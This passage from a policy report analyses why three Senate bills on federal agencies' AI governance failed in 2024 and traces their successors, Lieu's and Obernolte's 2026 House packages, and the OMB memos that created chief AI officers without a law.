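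Cost may explain Paul's vote, but it doesn't explain all seven well, because Romney, Scott and Hawley had voted in 2023 for the AI LEAD Act, which would have created much the same offices. They may have objected to the newer bill's rules on contracts and testing, or been less willing to back AI legislation in an election year. Peters acknowledged that Republican colleagues had "substantive concerns" and promised to work with them, according to the law firm Akin on JD Supra. Akin does not specify the concerns.

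The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would cost $86 million over 2025–2029, about eight times as much as either of the 2023 bills. Almost 90 percent of this was for the two purchasing pilots, which were optional and meant to make buying technology easier. The first accounted for $55 million and the second for $22 million. The analysts assumed that agencies would sign one new contract a year under each pilot, at the maximum value. The remaining $9 million was for new policies and reports.

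The committee's written case for the bill gave three examples of harm from automated systems: a drug-addiction score that led to patients being refused painkillers, a faulty translation in an immigration court, and a mortgage algorithm that rejected applicants of color. Only the immigration court example clearly involved a federal agency's own use of AI, so the other two supported the bill less directly. Government-sponsored companies used the mortgage algorithm, and their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, is one of the independent agencies that the substitute excluded.

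### Schumer's statement

The Senate Commerce Committee approved a group of AI bills on the same day, including the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, both of which the roadmap had named. Schumer praised both committees in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On The Commerce And Homeland Security Committees*, saying they had approved several bipartisan bills "building on the recommendations of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group."

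This is the closest any member of the working group came to endorsing one of the three bills. Schumer did not name the PREPARED for AI Act, but it was the only AI bill Peters's committee approved that day, so his praise for Peters must have included it. The programs he did mention, a national AI research resource and an AI safety institute, came from Commerce Committee bills. He did not promise a floor vote.

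It is doubtful that the bill was built on the roadmap, because Peters had been planning it since 2023.

### The three bills before and after the roadmap

| | AI Leadership Training Act | AI LEAD Act | PREPARED for AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | May 11, 2023 | July 13, 2023 | June 11, 2024 |
| Approved by the committee | May 17, 2023 | July 26, 2023 | July 31, 2024 |
| Reported to the Senate | November 2, 2023 | September 10, 2024 | December 16, 2024 |
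| Steps after the roadmap (May 15, 2024) | None | House companion; reported to the Senate | All |

The House companion to the AI LEAD Act, H.R. 8756, was introduced on June 14, 2024, a month after the roadmap. That date and the date of the committee's filing come from the index to the Congressional Record, in GovInfo's *AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment (AI LEAD) Act*. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's account of its work wrongly dates the filing to December 2024.

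More than 13 months passed between the committee's vote on the AI LEAD Act and the filing. The gap for the PREPARED for AI Act was four and a half months, and the bill reached the calendar 18 days before the Congress ended. FastDemocracy's *PREPARED for AI Act*, a bill-tracking page, lists its placement on the calendar as the last action. Other bills were also delayed. LegiList shows that Peters reported another bill from the July 31 meeting on December 9, and the Commerce Committee did not file one of its own AI bills until December 18, according to the U.S. Senate's *To provide a framework for artificial intelligence innovation and accountability* (2024).

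### Why none of them passed the Senate

None of the three bills received a floor vote, most likely because they lacked unanimous consent. Paul had voted against all three in committee and could have blocked any of them with a hold. This explanation is an inference, because senators often keep holds private and no record of a hold on these bills is readily available.

Lack of time is a reasonable explanation for why the PREPARED for AI Act did not pass, and a partial one for the AI LEAD Act. It does not explain the failure of the AI Leadership Training Act, which was on the calendar for 14 months. Either somebody objected to that bill or its supporters did not press hard enough for it.

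The Senate did pass other bills, including a children's online safety bill by 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024, and a Peters bill in September to create a task force on critical minerals. Peters had written the minerals bill with Romney and Lankford, both Republicans on the committee, whereas the Republican sponsors of the three AI bills all came from outside it. This is only one case, but it suggests that support from the committee's own Republicans may have mattered more than having a Republican sponsor.

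The election left even less time to pass the bills. MacKenzie's *In Pre-Election Push, Congress Sends AI Bills Through Committee* noted that Congress stopped legislative work in late September until after the vote. The AI LEAD Act had been on the calendar for only about two weeks when the break began. In November, Republicans won the presidency and a Senate majority, so Paul would replace Peters as chairman in January. Republicans who disliked the bills now had little reason to bargain over them, because the bills would soon lapse.

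The remaining route was to attach AI legislation to a larger bill that Congress had to pass. According to Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*, Schumer suggested adding election-related AI bills to a spending measure in September and other AI legislation to the defense bill in December. Competition for space was heavy, as senators had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the defense bill by August, 36 of them about AI.

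Schumer, Rounds and Heinrich, three of the working group's four members, offered one of these amendments. It concerned security rules for AI companies, according to *Two Easy Ways for the Returning Senate to Make AI Safer* by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The center treated the amendment as separate from the PREPARED for AI Act, which it wanted the full Senate to consider.

Negotiators do not appear to have put any of the three bills into the final defense or spending legislation. In its account of its work, the committee takes credit for provisions that passed inside larger packages, but does not say that any of these bills did. Negotiators may still have borrowed a smaller provision from one of them. All three bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

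### How unusual the outcome was

Of the 72 Peters bills that the committee sent to the floor during that Congress, 11 (about 15 percent) became law on their own. If each of the three AI bills independently had the same chance, the probability that all three would fail was about 61 percent (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). All three would therefore probably have failed even without any special resistance to AI legislation.

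The committee's wider record shows a similar rate. Excluding bills that name post offices, it sent 186 bills to the floor, and about 29 bills in its area became law. That is roughly 16 percent, although some of the 29 may have bypassed a committee vote.

The assumption of independence is wrong because the bills shared a chief sponsor, an opponent and a deadline, and two of them would have created many of the same offices. If all three had been certain to pass or fail together, the probability that all three would fail would have been 85 percent. The bills also had unequal chances, because the training bill would have cost little and had some Republican support in committee, while the PREPARED for AI Act had none and started late. The 15 percent figure leaves out bills that became law as part of larger packages, so it understates how often Peters's proposals succeeded.

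Three bills are also too few to show much about the roadmap's influence. Even if the roadmap had doubled each bill's chance of success from 15 to 30 percent, all three would still have failed about a third of the time.

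## What became of the bills and their ideas in 2025 and 2026

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Paul became chairman of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. He had voted against all three AI bills and could now decide whether the committee considered them. Peters became ranking member and announced later that month that he would not run for re-election in 2026.

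Peters's term ends on January 3, 2027, so the committee's Democrats will need a new leader. The parties choose chairs and ranking members at the start of each new Congress. Paul's Senate term runs until January 2029, so he could remain the committee's senior Republican.

The bills lost other supporters. Braun, the Republican sponsor of the AI Leadership Training Act, left the Senate to become governor of Indiana. Romney, who had supported both 2023 bills in committee, retired. Tillis, the Republican sponsor of the PREPARED for AI Act, announced in June 2025 that he would not seek another term.

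Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, had introduced the House companion to the AI LEAD Act with Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican. Connolly died in May 2025. He had told MeriTalk in 2024 that the government needed dedicated leadership to manage the disruption AI could bring.

### The three bills in the 119th Congress

None of the three bills appears to have been reintroduced. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list updated on August 3, 2026, includes none of them among its bills on federal agencies, but it covers only selected bills and could have missed a reintroduction. AGORA's *AI LEAD Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the 2024 House companion as defunct.

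Peters introduced another AI bill in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence and Critical Technology Workforce Framework Act (S. 1290). It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop standards and frameworks for the AI workforce, but would not require AI training for federal managers.

The bill closest to the training bill is the AI Training Extension Act of 2025 (H.R. 3775), introduced in the House by Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina. It would expand the 2022 training law within the executive branch. As of August 2026, it had not moved beyond introduction.

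Two other bills have confusingly similar names:

- The AI LEAD Act of September 2025 (S. 2937) deals with private companies. Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, introduced it with Hawley, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It would let people sue AI developers for harm under product liability rules. "LEAD" here stands for "Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development".
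- The AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339), from Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, would improve data and forecasts on how AI affects jobs. It has no rules for federal purchasing.

Some Republicans wanted new rules on what AI the government buys. Rick Scott, who had voted against the PREPARED for AI Act, sponsored the Senate version of the No Adversarial AI Act. According to Steptoe, it would bar agencies from buying or using AI from foreign adversaries, based on a list OMB would publish. This restriction depends on who made the system, whereas the PREPARED for AI Act's main rules depended on how an agency would use it.

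### Lieu's package

The AI LEAD Act returned as part of a larger House bill. In April 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8516, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Its subtitle "AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment" repeats almost word for word the text that Peters's committee approved in 2023.

The new text keeps a grammatical mistake from the earlier Senate bill, which requires chief AI officers to write guidance on uses that an agency "should not developing, procuring, or using". The 2024 House companion has the same error and the same main provisions, so Lieu's drafters could have worked from either chamber's text.

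They also introduced an error. GAO would include agencies' reasons for choosing a chief AI officer who is not a full-time employee in a report "required under section 316(a)", but the GAO reports are in section 315, and section 316 is about a directive from OMB. Congress could easily correct this.

One substantive change is a definition of "artificial intelligence system", a term the 2023 text did not define. The definition excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. The officers would have to monitor AI systems and review them for potential harm, so the exclusion could matter if agencies increasingly use AI through ordinary office software. The scope of the exclusion depends on what counts as a "common commercial product".

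Lieu's package contains only a few ideas similar to those in the PREPARED for AI Act. NIST would write standards, including minimum requirements, for AI systems that agencies or their contractors use, except national security systems. If Congress provided the money, NIST would also study existing standards for testing AI purchases and issue its own within 90 days of finishing the study. NIST would send each finished standard to the secretary of commerce to put into effect.

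This could eventually produce strict rules, but the package leaves most of their content to NIST. The PREPARED for AI Act would have put specific contract terms and bans on certain uses into law. Lieu's standards section is closer to another of his bills, the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026, than to Peters's bill.

Under the package, NIST would recommend training for agencies that buy AI, and chief AI officers would assess their agencies' training needs. The package includes no general AI course for federal managers.

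According to Steptoe, the package combines more than 20 proposals from the bipartisan House task force on AI that Obernolte and Lieu led in the previous Congress. Its breadth may make it harder to pass. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from the American Action Forum, a policy institute, shows that the House referred the package to seven committees. It had not moved beyond introduction by August 3, 2026.

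### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, six weeks after the date on Lieu's text, Obernolte released a second package with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Roll Call described the 269-page draft as focused mainly on the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on workers. The draft would override state laws on AI development for three years, a proposal that had already drawn significant opposition.

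The table of contents of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* has no heading on chief AI officers, agency purchasing or training for federal managers. The closest is section 122, which would have GAO identify risks and obstacles relating to AI in federal agencies. The draft would also have a federal AI center produce resources to help agencies evaluate AI systems, though agencies would not necessarily have to use those resources.

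Obernolte supported chief AI officers in one package, but his next had no visible role for them. The second package had a different purpose, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind. The June text was a discussion draft and had no bill number. In a statement reported by Gizmodo, Obernolte said the sponsors wanted comments so they could strengthen the draft before formally introducing it.

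### The defense bills

The annual defense bill was still the best chance for a small measure to become law. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 bill in December 2025. Its main AI provisions concern the Defense Department, including how it assesses AI models and secures its systems. None of the three bills appears to be in the law, although a law that large could contain a minor provision similar to one of theirs.

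The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense bill, H.R. 8800, on July 22, 2026. The Senate version, S. 4784, had only been introduced when Steptoe updated its list on August 3. Steptoe's one-sentence summary describes AI provisions for the Defense Department and doesn't mention government-wide chief AI officers or purchasing rules, but a summary that short could omit them.

### How presidents created the offices without Congress

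Presidents had begun setting rules for agencies' use of AI before Peters wrote his bills. In December 2020, President Trump ordered agencies to follow a set of principles and to list their uses of AI. President Biden went much further in an October 2023 executive order, directing OMB to set up a council on agency AI and to issue guidance requiring each agency to name a chief AI officer.

OMB issued that guidance, memo M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, seven weeks before the Senate roadmap appeared. Agencies had 60 days to name their officers, so the deadline fell 12 days after the roadmap's release. The 24 largest agencies also had to form AI governance boards and publish strategies.

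The memo set minimum safeguards for uses of AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to assess the likely effects, test the system in realistic conditions, monitor it and train the staff who operated it. If an agency could not meet these requirements by December 1, 2024, it had to stop using the system unless it had an extension or a waiver.

The PREPARED for AI Act had proposed a similar structure in June 2024, with the same leadership for agency boards and the same "principal basis" test for high-risk uses. Givens, whose organization supported the bill, praised it for "codifying transparency, risk evaluation, and other safeguards", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

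In a fall 2024 purchasing memo, M-24-18, OMB then told agencies to manage risks when buying AI, protect government data and avoid depending on one supplier. The Biden administration had thus adopted versions of many of the PREPARED for AI Act's purchasing rules before the bill reached the Senate calendar.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. Three days later, he ordered OMB to revise both memos. OMB replaced them on April 3 with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it.

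The new memos put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly, but they kept the chief AI officers, the council and the boards. They merged the categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety into one, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies a year to apply the minimum safeguards to it. M-25-22 favored American-made AI and told agencies to prevent suppliers from training commercial systems on non-public government data without permission.

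In July 2025, Trump also ordered agencies to buy large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, only if they met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". In December, OMB explained in memo M-26-04 how agencies should put these principles into contracts. The Fair Artificial Intelligence Realization Act, a House bill from Harriet Hageman of Wyoming, would put a similar rule into law. None of Peters's three bills had such a requirement.

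### What agencies already have to do

The table compares the bills with OMB's policies before and after April 2025.

| Duty | The three bills | 2024 memos | 2025 memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Every agency | Every agency | Every agency |
| Government-wide council | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Senior board on AI | Large agencies | Large agencies | Large agencies |
| Published or written AI strategy | Every agency | Large agencies | Large agencies |
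| Tests before high-risk use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discrimination | Agency considers whether to assess effects on civil rights | Separate duty to find and reduce it | Covered by a general impact assessment |
| Notice of decisions AI helped make | Yes, in plain language | Yes, for people adversely affected | No separate duty |
| Human review or appeal | No right to appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, where appropriate |
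| Limits on suppliers' use of government data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bans on emotion inference and social scoring | Yes, with conditions | No general ban | No general ban |
| AI course for all managers | Yes | No | No |

Agencies already have most of the offices that the AI LEAD Act would have created. The largest gap is the yearly course for every manager, which was the central idea of the AI Leadership Training Act. OMB requires suitable training for people who operate high-impact AI but has not created that course. Among the PREPARED for AI Act's ideas, the main one not adopted is its list of banned uses.

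OMB's current policy goes further than the bills on some points. M-25-21 requires an agency to stop a high-impact use that does not meet the minimum safeguards, unless the agency has a waiver. The PREPARED for AI Act did not expressly require an agency to stop a use whose risks outweighed its benefits. The memo also gives people affected by AI decisions an opportunity for human review, which the bill did not provide.

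### What a law would add

OMB could currently drop the chief AI officers by issuing another memo. The AI LEAD Act would prevent this by establishing the positions in law, and it would require large agencies' officers to hold senior rank. Agencies would have to tell Congress whom they had appointed, and GAO would report on how well the officers and boards worked.

This protection would be temporary, because Lieu's package keeps the expiry clause from the Senate committee's version. That clause is tied to a new OMB directive due within five years. MeriTalk, by contrast, described the 2024 House companion as making the chief AI officers' council permanent.

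The change of president in 2025 partly tested whether the officers needed this protection. Their positions survived without a law, even though the new administration revoked the order they were based on. But the memos no longer included the separate duties on discrimination and notice.

The AI LEAD Act would probably not have saved those two duties in their original form. It told agencies to reduce algorithmic discrimination but left most of the detail to OMB and the officers it provided for. The PREPARED for AI Act would have preserved a duty to give notice by writing it into law. For people affected by government decisions, the failure of the PREPARED for AI Act may therefore have mattered more than the failure of the AI LEAD Act.

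The PREPARED for AI Act would also have given Congress a copy of every waiver. Under the memos, agencies report waivers to OMB, which can choose how strictly to police them.

The Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to inventory their uses of AI, but only for about five years, until around the start of 2028. OMB could continue the inventories after that, but it would be relying on executive policy rather than a statute.

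### The measures the roadmap named

None of the six measures named in the roadmap appears to have become law in the 118th Congress. Even the two the Senate Commerce Committee had approved, the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act, lapsed in January 2025.

Their closest successors in the 119th Congress were all still at the introduction stage on August 3, 2026:

| Measure the roadmap named | Closest successor |
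|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | Bills of the same name from Obernolte (H.R. 2385) and Young (S. 4441) |
| AI Grand Challenges Act | Bills of the same name from Lieu (H.R. 7434) and Cory Booker (S. 3809) |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, section 202 | Young's Future of Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 3952), mainly about a federal AI standards center |
| Workforce DATA Act | No bill of the same name readily found; the AI DATA Act (S. 4742) covers similar ground |
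| Small Business Technological Advancement Act | None readily found |
| S. 3050, section 3 | None readily found |

American Action Forum reports that under the new grand challenges bill, winners of at least one competition, on detecting or treating cancer, would receive $10 million or more. Other prizes would be worth at least $1 million.

Both 2026 House packages also have sections on grand challenges and on a national AI research resource, the main subject of the CREATE AI Act. The National Science Foundation started a pilot of the resource in January 2024 under Biden's executive order, without waiting for a law, much as OMB created the chief AI officers without the AI LEAD Act.

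By this measure, the named bills did somewhat better than the committee's. Three of the six have successors with the same or nearly the same title, while none of the committee's three bills has a successor that is easy to find as a separate bill.

The difference could easily be chance. If three of the nine measures were bound to return and being named made no difference, all three would come from the named six about 24 percent of the time (20 of the 84 possible combinations).

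The two groups also differed in other ways. Some of the bills the working group named were its own members' bills. Heinrich sponsored the original CREATE AI Act, and Young worked on both the Future of AI Innovation Act and the Workforce DATA Act. Young remained in the Senate and reintroduced or revised two of the measures himself, and he might well have done so even if the roadmap had never mentioned them.

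The result also depends on how survival is defined. Lieu's package contains nearly all of the AI LEAD Act, so one of the committee's three bills is still before Congress in substance. The evidence is weaker for the grand challenges in Section 202 of the Future of AI Innovation Act, because Steptoe's summary of Young's new bill does not mention them.

Several AI bills that the roadmap did not name have advanced further in Congress than any it did. In June 2026 the House passed the SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act, which would require the Small Business Administration to report to Congress every year on its use of AI. It is a narrow bill with a Republican and a Democratic sponsor. The House had also passed two bills in January to help small businesses learn about AI.
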